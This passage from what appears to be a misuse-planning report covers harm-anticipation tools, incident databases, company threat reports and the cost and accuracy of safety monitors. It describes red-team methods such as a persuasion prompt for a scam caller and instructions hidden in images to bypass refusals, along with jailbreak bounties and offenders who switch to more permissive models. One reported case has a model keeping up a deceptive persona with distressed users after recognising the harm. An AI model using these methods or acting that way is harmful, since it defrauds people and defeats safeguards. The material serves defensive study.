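A more basic limitation of AHA! for misuse planning is that its stories begin with a system's mistakes. In pilot runs, some stories left open what the organisation would do with the system's verdict, and both the crowd and GPT-3 described problematic uses of the system. The researchers wanted consequences instead, so they made the wording more specific. A team planning for misuse should probably leave the organisation's response open.

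Wang and colleagues built Farsight, a tool that works inside the software in which developers write prompts. In preliminary interviews with ten Google employees, none of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered harms while writing a prompt. Farsight displays a warning symbol beside the prompt and retrieves news reports of past incidents that resemble the prompt. A model also suggests possible uses, including misuses, the people they could affect and the harms they could cause. The developer can edit all of these suggestions.

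The evaluation had 42 participants, all from one large technology company, in three groups of 14. One group used Farsight, another used a lighter version of it, and the third used a written guide that combined Microsoft's routine with a list of 20 categories of harm. Everyone first listed the harms of an email summariser without help, then used their assigned tool on a different product, and finally listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help.

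On the last task, the Farsight group listed an average of 2.4 more harms than on the first, and the group with the lighter version listed 3.0 more. The group with the written guide listed almost the same number on both tasks. In another comparison, 28 participants used both the guide and a version of Farsight, and they listed about four more harms with Farsight. Raters did not judge the harms more likely or more severe in either comparison, but they agreed with each other so little that a modest difference in quality would have been hard to detect.

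Farsight also prompted participants to think about deliberate misuse more than the guide did. Participants liked the news reports less than its other features, partly because the reports often had little to do with the product. They did the final task immediately after using the tool, so the study can't show whether the habit lasts.

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) is designed to find more relevant incidents by comparing a product with 2,034 recorded incidents on both wording and features such as technology, field of use and type of output. For Selzy, an email marketing tool, it picked a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A method that compared only wording picked one in which Amazon's Alexa had suggested a dangerous physical challenge. RiskLens then generates a scenario for the product, suggests safeguards, and rates the scenario's likelihood,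 harmfulness and urgency. Users can adjust these ratings.

GPT-4o rated the incidents chosen by RiskLens above those chosen by the wording-only method in 212 of 246 comparisons (86%). GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores used to train RiskLens, so the result partly reflects how GPT-4o scores relevance. To check GPT-4o's judgements, one of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and a second verified those judgements, which matched GPT-4o's for 86% of the pairs.

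The user study is weaker because it had no control group and only the participants rated their plans. Twenty-one graduate students and researchers drew up a plan for assessing a product's risks, used RiskLens and then had the chance to revise the plan. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. But people who have just spent up to two hours on a task may well think their work has improved, whatever tool they used. Participants were also more confident that they were considering a broader range of risks than that they had improved how they set priorities.

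None of these studies followed a product after launch, so none measured whether anticipating harms prevented them. The same is true of *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study in which teams completed assessment forms for hypothetical video chatbots. Farsight did help people list more harms than a written guide did, and users of AHA! and RiskLens valued the ideas those tools gave them. AHA! used GPT-3 and RiskLens used GPT-4o, both far behind current models, so newer versions may well write better scenarios, though teams would still have to decide which ones matter most.

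A stronger study would randomly assign product teams to use a tool or not, then compare complaints, near misses and incidents over the following year. It would also have to record what each team did about the misuses it listed. Several Farsight participants complained that the tool identified problems without suggesting what to do about them, and one said it left them anxious about misuse they could do little to stop.

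### What people foresee and what they miss

People seem to think of faulty products more readily than abusive users. Most participants in Wang and colleagues' study began with technical failures, such as a wrong summary, before using any tool. A much larger survey experiment found a similar pattern among the public.

For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 US adults in August 2025, with a small replacement sample that September. They wrote 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso, most of them based on real incidents. Each scenario had two versions. In one, participants read only about an ordinary use, such as finding a nut-free recipe, and were asked what could go wrong. In the other, they also read about the failure, here a recipe containing nuts, and were asked how likely it was. Each participant was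 randomly assigned one version of one scenario, giving 48 conditions of about 20 people each.

Participants who had to come up with a failure themselves mostly mentioned poor-quality output (27.8% of answers) or invented information (26.7%). They rarely mentioned malicious use, although it is common in published incident reports and the researchers had written two scenarios around it. In one, a newspaper writer uses the chatbot to invent a fatal train accident.

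When participants read about failures, they rated those caused by users as more likely than most other kinds. For example, everyone who read about students using the chatbot to write their essays called it very likely. People may therefore recognise misuse easily when they read about it, even if they don't think of it themselves.

Li and colleagues note that a design flaw could explain part of this result. Most scenarios asked participants to imagine themselves as the chatbot's user, which may have discouraged them from seeing users as a source of harm. The sample was also unusual, since 93% had used generative AI. The participants were members of the public, so the experiment can't show what a trained safety team would miss.

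Teams should ask "Who would abuse this, and how?" separately for each feature, because asking only "What could go wrong?" will probably produce a list of malfunctions. The harms people anticipate also depend on the setting. The same failure of common sense led participants to worry about false beliefs when the chatbot was helping with a trivia night, and about bodily injury when it was suggesting recipes for a guest with a nut allergy.

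### What red teaming adds

In red teaming, testers act as attackers or ordinary users and try to make a product cause harm. This shows whether a scenario on the list can happen and sometimes reveals one that nobody had listed. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 such operations at Microsoft up to October 2024.

The testers describe a threat in five parts: the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness and the impact. In one case, similar to the phone call to the grandmother, the system was a leading language model and the actor was a scammer. The testers wrote a prompt that assured the model nobody would be hurt and gave it persuasion techniques. They then connected it to software that turned its text into natural speech and the victim's speech into text. The weakness was inadequate safety training, and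 the impact was that a victim could lose money or have their identity stolen. The testers produced a working demonstration of an automated scam caller but did not measure how many people it would fool.

The team also played users who were distressed rather than malicious, including one who expressed an intention to self-harm, to see how a chatbot would respond.

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the harm and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it. Testers should consider what the model can do and where people will use it, since a model can do more damage summarising patient records than helping someone write fiction. Standard safety tests can't replace this work because they cover only harms that someone has already defined. Software can try thousands of prompts and estimate how often a failure occurs, but the researchers' team still needed people who understood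 other languages and cultures, and specialists to judge answers on subjects such as medicine.

Another of their lessons is that simple methods often work as well as mathematically sophisticated attacks, or better. The team tested one model that accepts both images and text. It usually refused typed requests for help with something illegal, but it often complied when the testers placed the malicious instructions on top of an image. Adding text to an image takes little skill, so a team shouldn't give a scenario a low likelihood score just because the product has a safeguard against it.

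Red teaming can replace some of the guesswork in the ranking with a test. For voice cloning, testers could upload clips from public videos and count how many the product accepts. That would measure how easy the misuse is, but not how many people will attempt it. Some misuse requires no trick, like the plainly worded request for a bank message, so testers should try polite requests as well as attacks.

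Microsoft's own staff wrote the account, which gives no figures on how much harm the testing prevented. The red team finds weaknesses, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect the work ever to be complete, and aim instead to make misuse require more from attackers than they gain from it.

### Misuses that nobody listed

Users will find uses that even a careful team didn't imagine. Participants in the Farsight study most often said that the hardest part of the exercise was imagining different uses, and one remarked that edge cases often appear only once people work with a product. An expert who checked Li and colleagues' scenarios wasn't sure when any use of a general-purpose chatbot could count as "unanticipated". *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* adds that expert-led assessments may overlook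 effects on social behaviour and differences between cultures.

A company can keep updating its list of possible misuses from real incidents. RiskLens adds new products and incidents every month. Its first collection, through October 2024, had 346 incidents, and Tang and colleagues had added 1,688 more by June 2026. Over the same period, AI agents that act on their own rose from 1% to 18% of newly collected products. A list that a team wrote in 2024 and never updated would probably contain little about such agents. When the researchers tested the original ranking method on 150 of the later products, GPT-4o still preferred that method's top choice to the wording-only method's in 85% of cases.

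This is a good reason to update the list, but it only partly answers the objection. A misuse enters a public database after it has happened and someone has reported it, which is too late for the first victims. Tang and colleagues also caution that a collection can grow and still omit an important distinction, such as whether the people at risk are children. Complaints to the company and its own near misses will probably reach it sooner than press reports do, so the team should check those first when it revises its scores.

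The playbook also needs a general entry for misuse that fits no scenario. Like the other entries, it should state who may act and how staff save the evidence. If a similar case comes up again, the team can write a scenario for it and score it with the others.

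## Incident databases and company reports on actual misuse

Fraud and impersonation make up the largest share of the public record of AI misuse, which consists mainly of incident databases and AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned. A team that has ranked its own misuse scenarios can check its ranking against this record.

### An early taxonomy

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sorts 191 cases of deliberate misuse that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, found the cases with a tool that scans millions of websites and social media posts, and with a keyword search of news sites and blogs. Two of them read each report independently and discussed any disagreements. The study excludes malfunctions with no identifiable person behind them.

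Their taxonomy has ten tactics that exploit what a model does well.

| Tactic | What the person does | Reported example |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Acts as a real person in real time | Robocalls in President Biden's voice, apparently to discourage voters in New Hampshire |
| Appropriated likeness | Alters or reuses a real person's image | Photos of detained Indian wrestlers, changed to show them smiling |
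| Sockpuppeting | Invents people and runs accounts for them | Fake accounts that defended the UAE's presidency of a climate summit |
| Intimate imagery without consent | Makes sexual images of a real adult | Celebrities' faces in explicit images |
| Child sexual abuse material | Makes sexual images of children | Such material on sale on a shopping site |
| Falsification | Fabricates evidence, documents or events | Generated images of the Israel-Hamas conflict |
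| Intellectual property infringement | Copies someone's work without permission | A replica of an author's book on Amazon |
| Counterfeit | Imitates a brand or style and passes it off as real | Fraudulent copies of the chatbots Bard and ChatGPT |
| Scaling and amplification | Automates or multiplies content | Mass emails to US state legislators |
| Targeting and personalisation | Tailors content to particular victims | Phishing emails written with WormGPT |

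Eight further tactics attack the AI system itself. They include jailbreaking, which means getting round a model's safeguards, and extracting a model's parameters.

One scenario can combine several tactics. The fraudulent bank message is a counterfeit, and sending it to thousands of phones adds scaling. The call to the grandmother in a copied voice is impersonation.

Fake depictions of people and falsified evidence were the most common tactics, and the people behind them mostly wanted to sway opinion, defraud someone or make money. Most used features that anyone could find and operate. The attacks on AI systems were largely demonstrations by researchers. CoSAI's sample playbooks concentrate on such attacks, which were rare among real offenders at the time.

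Marchal and colleagues also found uses that broke no terms of service but troubled them, such as political messages that blur the line between authentic and deceptive content. They warn that press reports tend to miss covert operations and less visible harms. Their cases also predate the wide use of AI agents.

### Current counts

In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) grouped the 148 incidents added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026. Scams, impersonation and fraud formed the largest group, with 27 incidents. Another 25 involved political influence operations, and 12 involved synthetic sexual imagery. Much of the rest, including robotaxi crashes and invented citations in court filings, did not involve abusive users.

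Many of the scams would fit a scenario list for voice or image tools. In one, a caller reportedly used a generated copy of a daughter's voice to extort $13,000 from a Washington man. In two others, scammers reportedly sent families generated pictures of their missing dogs and asked for money to pay the vet. A cryptocurrency scam reportedly used a deepfake of Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, and took nearly $1 million from an older person in Ontario.

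The size of each group depends heavily on where the editors looked. Of the 25 influence entries, 14 appear from their titles to concern Kosovo. Atherton noticed manipulated media around the country's election, then searched back through the local press. Without those 14 entries, influence operations would have ranked below sexual imagery. At least two of the remaining 11 are malfunctions in which a chatbot misjudged a genuine photo or video. Atherton warns against using the group sizes to measure how often harms occur.

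Fraud also leads when the whole AI Incident Database is classified. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a research project, uses a language model to sort the database's entries by type of risk. In an earlier version of its *AI Incident Tracker*, 329 of the 426 incidents with malicious actors (77%) involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The project reports that in the current version, malicious actors are still the largest category, fraud still dominates that category, and about half of all incidents are intentional. The project's pilot comparison with human reviewers used only ten incident reports, according to the *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Because the tracker draws on the AI Incident Database, it can't independently confirm the database's pattern.

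The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, by contrast, scans the news automatically. In early December 2026, it held about 19,565 incidents and hazards. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm, and the software applies the term broadly. Recent entries include Elon Musk's warnings about human extinction and a talk in which the Greek prime minister told students about deepfakes. A company can search the monitor for examples that resemble its product, but the total does not indicate how much misuse occurs.

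Even the count for a single year varies by source. TechRound (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database logged 346 cases in 2025, more than half of them involving deepfakes, while the website Globaia cites 362. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the database keeps revising its figures for past years, which is a likely reason for the difference.

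### Accounts banned for cyber misuse

AI companies can see prompts that never reach the press. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and investigators had found the accounts. The sample includes only banned accounts with enough detail to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use. The researchers summarised what each account did, extracted the techniques and recorded 13,873 observations.

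Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used AI to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement (moving through a network after breaking in). The accounts were all banned and well documented, and this selection probably favours people who used Claude heavily. Someone who asked for one harmless-looking piece of code and assembled the malware elsewhere would leave little to analyse.

The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds three components:

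risk score = threat posed by the actor + the model's contribution + actual or potential impact

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. If someone builds working malware and investigators find no victim, multiplication gives a score of zero, while addition still counts the threat from the actor and the help the model gave. The drawback is that the sum measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

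The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Anthropic's classifiers also feed into the score, so changing them could shift it. But the requests also changed. Use of AI to find accounts inside a compromised network rose 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell 8.6%. This makes a real shift towards live intrusions plausible, though its size is uncertain.

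An attacker's apparent skill is a weak warning signal of danger. Technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the full score. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts, but received the maximum risk score of 100. It stood out because it had an AI agent carry out one stage of the attack after another with little human input. A playbook for a coding agent should therefore escalate requests to work inside someone else's network, especially when the agent is running several stages by itself.

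Anthropic changed several safeguards after the study. It expanded its classifiers and activation probes to cover techniques associated with high scores, and it is developing signals to detect autonomous attacks. On its most capable models, it blocks requests such as ransomware development in real time. It uses a verification programme for requests that both attackers and defenders might make, so that security professionals can continue their work.

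### Threat reports from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives the widest view from a single company, covering activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Harm area | One of the cases |
|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters group stole data and extorted companies; one of them searched 1.8 million Android apps for exposed passwords and keys |
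| Influence operations | A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles |
| Surveillance | A consultant built a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service |
| Scams and fraud | A studio ran more than 20 deceptive dating apps |
| Biological misuse | Researchers sought help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily |
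| Conventional weapons | A group in Yemen developed guidance software and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success |
| Distillation | Operators linked to Alibaba collected more than 151 million exchanges to train rival models |

Anthropic chose these cases as the "most notable and novel" and states that they aren't typical misuse. This choice affects the mix of cases, with nine influence operations and only one fraud network in the report, whereas fraud is the largest group in the latest AI Incident Database roundup. Most content from the influence operations drew little or no genuine engagement. The main exceptions were operations whose content state media broadcast to their existing audiences.

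OpenAI has published more on ordinary fraud. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks in about 20 months, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Scam centres that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria added ChatGPT to their existing methods, mostly to translate, write messages and fill social media accounts. One centre in Myanmar also used it to organise work schedules and assign dormitory places.

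OpenAI divides these scams into three steps: the "ping" makes contact, the "zing" stirs up excitement or panic, and the "sting" takes the money. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) applies this pattern to a network it calls "Date Bait". Paid advertisements for a dating service targeted Indonesian men interested in golf and yachts. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent them to Telegram, where staff pressed them to complete "missions" that each cost more than the last. Finally, the scammers invented further fees, took what they could and blocked the victim.

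The scammers' own messages suggest they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI couldn't verify either figure, and most threat reports have the same limitation.

A second network, "False Witness", posed as law firms that recover money for fraud victims. It forged bar association cards and demanded fees in advance. The pensioner who lost her savings to the bank message would be an obvious target. A playbook should therefore warn victims about strangers who offer to get their money back.

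The influence cases in the same report include a user linked to Chinese law enforcement and a content farm connected to the Russian network Rybar. Some of the AI-written posts drew tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch drew almost none. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. Reviewers can't judge from the text alone how far a post will spread, so they also need to look for information about its distribution.

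### A network of fake dating apps

Anthropic's one fraud case shows how little a single conversation may reveal about a fraud. An app studio in China advertised its dating services as fully human, but about three quarters of the profiles were AI personas, and Claude wrote most of their messages. Users paid for extra messages with in-app coins.

Anthropic doesn't disclose what first alerted it to the studio. Its account begins with two weeks of traffic in April 2026, in which investigators found more than 4,700 personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in that time, almost 170,000 a day.

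The studio's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed the payments or the deception. The studio did instruct the personas never to admit they were automated and to deflect requests for video calls. When a user needed convincing, a paid human worker made the call. In a few sampled conversations, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, the model's reasoning identified the harm, but the model still replied in character.

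The studio also hid what it was doing from the app stores. One component changed the apps' interface during store review, and the developers varied the code across more than 20 apps so that the stores couldn't easily link them. They bought access to Claude through resellers that rotated accounts.

Anthropic banned the accounts it could attribute to the operation, including throwaway accounts and those of the studio's employees. It gave Apple and Google details of the publishers and the methods for evading review, and it alerted the other AI companies whose models the studio used. Anthropic says it used lessons from its cases to strengthen its safeguards, but it names no specific change after this case. It does report recently launching classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, after investigating several cases in that area.

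A company's internal record should fill both gaps by noting the first signal of misuse and what the company changed in response. Staff need the first signal to tell whether they found the case through a monitor or by luck, and they need a record of the change to test later whether it works.

### Several models in one operation

The dating studio used Claude for conversation, a smaller model from another provider to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to edit profile pictures. Each provider saw only its own part of the operation. OpenAI describes a similar division of work in "Stop News", a Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video generator.

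Other offenders switch models when one refuses. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it declined. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. In Anthropic's chikungunya case, the developers of a platform for researchers automated the switch. Their software sent biology questions to more permissive models, and a test failed if the software sent Claude a question that Claude would normally reject.

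Refusing still makes sense, since it can slow an offender down or leave them with a weaker tool. But the company can't assume that the harm has stopped. The surveillance system in Mali runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant from Claude.

A playbook should name contacts at other providers, app stores and social media platforms, and state what staff may share with them. Anthropic found a Kenyan influence operation after a tip from OpenAI, and OpenAI used an Anthropic report to connect an operation to an actor it had already banned. Both companies are large and have dedicated investigators. A small deployer may have no such contacts, so its model provider is the obvious place to start.

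### Return after a ban

Many banned users open new accounts. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform in May 2026, but the operator was back within days, and within weeks the developers were using consumer subscriptions under new identities. "Stop News" also returned after OpenAI exposed it in October 2024, with fewer images and more video scripts.

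After WhatsApp banned one Cambodian network's investment groups, the operators told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported the groups. Closing an account may therefore not protect people who already trust the scammer. If the company that closes the account can identify those people, or knows which platform they use, someone needs to warn them.

Companies try to recognise banned users who return by their behaviour. After the Bangladesh case, Anthropic built detection around the operation's habits, such as its fixed batches of headlines and stories. It also bans whole organisations where it can identify them, and may require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or access from an unsupported country. There is little evidence that these measures keep banned users out, because Anthropic doesn't report how many return or how many of those it finds.

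A playbook should call for keeping a case open for some weeks after a ban, with one person responsible for checking new accounts for the same pattern.

Stolen access needs different treatment. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. That traffic appears to the provider to come from the customer, so suspending the customer outright would punish a victim. It is better to cancel the key, call the customer and help them issue a new one. Every deployer should plan for this, since another group stole keys from an AI vendor and then used similar methods to attack about thirty AI companies in four days.

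### Why there is no rate of misuse

A rate needs the number of harmful uses and the total number of uses. Incident databases have neither, and a company that knows its total traffic still has to work from the harmful uses it detected. The number of cases that reaches the public is roughly:

published cases = actual cases × share detected × share published

Suppose people use a product for 1,000 scams in a year. The company detects 10% of them and publishes 5% of those, or five cases. The next year there are again 1,000 scams, but a better monitor detects 20%. The company still publishes 5% of what it detects, which is now ten cases, so misuse appears to have doubled even though it hasn't changed.

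OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them, which is the closest these reports come to giving a rate. OpenAI doesn't explain how it made the estimate, and counting scams that its investigators missed would lower the ratio. It also suits the company to publish this figure and accounts of successful bans, though the accounts often include technical details that outsiders can check.

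The sources are also not always independent of one another. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026), an entry in the monitor, covers a company's analysis of 832 banned accounts. Counting both the entry and the company's study would count the same evidence twice.

### What to plan for first

Playbooks for most products that generate text, voices or images for the public should cover fraud and impersonation first. These are the most common types of misuse in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's investigators find them repeatedly, and they were already prominent in the cases from 2023 and 2024. Each source misses different cases, so their agreement is stronger evidence than any one count. Political deception should have its own entry before elections, or if the product can post or send messages in bulk.

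The playbook for a coding agent needs its entries in a different order, with malware and network intrusion at the top. Weapons, biological research and distillation mostly concern providers of capable models. A small deployer can usually cover them with a short entry that tells staff to preserve the evidence and call the provider.

The record of actual misuse should change a scenario's likelihood score but not its severity score. The latest roundup has only 11 entries about chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar risks, fewer than half as many as for scams. Some of those entries involve deaths, so these scenarios would still get a full plan under the severity rule used for the voice-cloning product.

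## Controlled tests of systems that screen prompts and outputs

Controlled tests can show how much misuse a monitor misses, which a company's own records cannot. The most detailed published tests deal with weapons information and hacking, so they are less useful to a company worried mainly about fraud.

### Five kinds of monitor

The simplest monitors compare content with a list. A blocklist contains forbidden words, phrases or web addresses. Hash matching checks files: a program computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of an image and looks it up in a database of hashes of known illegal images. Both checks are almost instant and cost very little, but neither detects anything that isn't already listed. Hash matching can identify a known abuse image that a user uploads, but not an image the product has just generated, because the database has no entry for it. *Large Language Models in the Abuse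 Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes how moderation once meant searching for particular slurs and insults. These searches do little against scams such as fraudulent bank messages.

A classifier is trained on thousands of texts that people or other models have labeled as harmful or harmless, until its scores fit the labels. Larger classifiers handle context better than small ones, but they are slower and can add noticeably to the cost of running the product. When the rules change, the company usually has to collect new examples and retrain the classifier.

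The third kind is a general language model that receives a written policy with the content and decides whether the content breaks the policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models work this way and also output their reasoning. Staff can change a rule by editing the policy text, which takes hours instead of weeks, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the approach for new, fast-changing or subtle harms, and for companies with too few examples to train a classifier.

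OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* warns that the models need too much time and computing power to check everything on a large platform, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate. Maginative reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of OpenAI's total computing in some launches. Kath and colleagues cite a study in which models with heavy safety training labelled too many messages as abusive, while some other models labelled too few.

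An activation probe reads the model's internal activity instead of its text. For every token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number into that range. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. Earlier work at Anthropic, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*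 (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues), found that such probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model.

A probe that needs little computation can still delay a model's output. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, held back each piece of text until a probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing the model's four processors, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth processor just for the probe cut the loss to 0.6%, but the company has to pay for that processor. A probe also needs access to the model's activations, so the small firm that rents a model for its writing assistant can't add one and depends on the provider to do so.

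A stateful monitor considers earlier messages or conversations when it evaluates the current one. It can be a classifier, a language model or a probe. Memory helps when no single message reveals the harm, but it can require much more computation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that if a monitor rereads the whole conversation at every message, the total text it reads grows with the square of the conversation's length. For 72 messages of equal length, it reads 2,628 messages' worth of text instead of 72. Storing earlier computations reduces the work, and some probes avoid the problem by carrying forward a fixed-size summary.

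| Monitor | Cost | Delay | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist or hash matching | Almost none | Almost none | Known phrases and files |
| Trained classifier | Low to moderate, depending on size | Short; some score text while the model writes | A settled rule with many labelled examples |
| Language model with a written policy | High | Often too long for every message | New or subtle harms |
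| Activation probe | Very low, plus some load on the servers | A fraction of a second | Continuous checks by whoever runs the model |
| Stateful monitor | Rises with the amount of history it reads | Depends on the monitor type | Harm that shows only across messages |

### Passing doubtful cases to a more expensive check

Large services arrange their monitors in a cascade to avoid running the slowest one on every request. A fast check examines all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one. People may then review anything still flagged. The first check can be oversensitive because a false alarm at that stage only triggers a second check, which the user may never notice.

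*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces cascades, in which a fast first check decides what a slower one examines, to 2001 work on finding objects in photographs. The first step in that work needed little computation and quickly discarded most of the negative examples. OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose which content its reasoning model examines, and sometimes runs the slower check in the background while the user carries on. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use cascades that begin with a probe.

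In Anthropic's version, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier during a month-long trial. For those exchanges, the system combined both scores, giving the probe's slightly more weight. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two tend to make different mistakes, so combining their scores works better than using the classifier alone.

A cascade can't catch harm that its first check misses, so that check has to flag nearly all of it. The second check then has to remove false alarms without discarding too many real cases.

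### The arithmetic of rare harm

Three measures describe how well a monitor does this:

- recall = harmful cases flagged / all harmful cases
- false-positive rate = harmless cases flagged / all harmless cases
- precision = harmful cases flagged / all cases flagged

Recall and the false-positive rate describe the monitor's performance on harmful and harmless cases, respectively. Precision also depends on how common harm is, so when harm is rare, precision can be very low even if recall and the false-positive rate look excellent.

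Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are seriously harmful. The first check catches 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The second check keeps 90% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones.

| Stage | Harmful | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | – |
| Flagged by the first check | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
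| Kept by the second check | about 85 | about 200 | 30% |

People would have about 285 cases to read each day, which would take about 48 hours at ten minutes per case. More than two-thirds of the cases would be harmless, and the two checks together would miss about 15 harmful conversations.

The example assumes that the number of harmful conversations is known, which no service can be sure of. It also assumes that each check is as accurate on live traffic as in testing, and that each harmful conversation can be recognised on its own. The second check's rates must be measured on conversations that the first has already flagged. A company that measured them on ordinary traffic would probably overestimate the second check's accuracy, because harmless conversations that one check wrongly flags are more likely to be wrongly flagged by another. Ten minutes is an average, and a long conversation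 in a foreign language could take an hour.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most.

| Change | Cases for people to read | Share really harmful | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 285 | 30% | 48 |
| 10 harmful conversations a day | 209 | 4% | 35 |
| 1,000 harmful conversations a day | 1,055 | 81% | 176 |
| First check wrongly flags 1% instead of 0.1% | 2,085 | 4% | 348 |

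Even a false-positive rate of 1% means seven times as much reading here for the same 85 real cases. Researchers often test monitors at rates of 5% or 10%, so the first thing to look for in a published result is the false-positive rate at which the monitor achieved its recall.

### Blocking requests for weapons information

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow, such as explaining school chemistry, and what to block, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes thousands of examples of each, and other programs translate and reword them. Anthropic then trains two classifiers on these examples, one for prompts and one for outputs. The output classifier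 scores the answer at every token, so it can stop the model halfway through a sentence.

Anthropic first had people try to break a prototype. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. None of their 113 reports showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product.

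For a second test, Anthropic trained smaller classifiers to block information on chemical weapons and expanded the list of harmless topics. It ran them against 5,681 automatically generated attempts of kinds that were not in the training data. The model's own safety training blocked 14% of the attempts, and the classifiers raised that to over 95%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes as not statistically significant. The system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

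The 95% and the 4,720 hours are often mentioned together but belong to different systems. Human testers spent the 4,720 hours on a version that refused too often to be sold, while the 95% comes from automated attempts on a version with an acceptable refusal rate. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a later bug bounty produced one universal jailbreak. Refusals rose only slightly on average, but the increase was more noticeable for harmless chemistry questions, so a chemistry teacher would get more refusals than most people.

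Cunningham and colleagues describe the successor system. Further testing had shown that judging prompts and outputs separately left gaps, so they replaced the prompt classifier with one that reads each answer together with the request. This was more robust but used 50% more compute. They then put a classifier that used less compute in front of it, and finally replaced that first-stage classifier with a probe. They tested each design with human attackers, and counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got substantial answers to more than five of eight target questions.

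| Design | Computing cost of monitoring (first generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation: separate prompt and output classifiers | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
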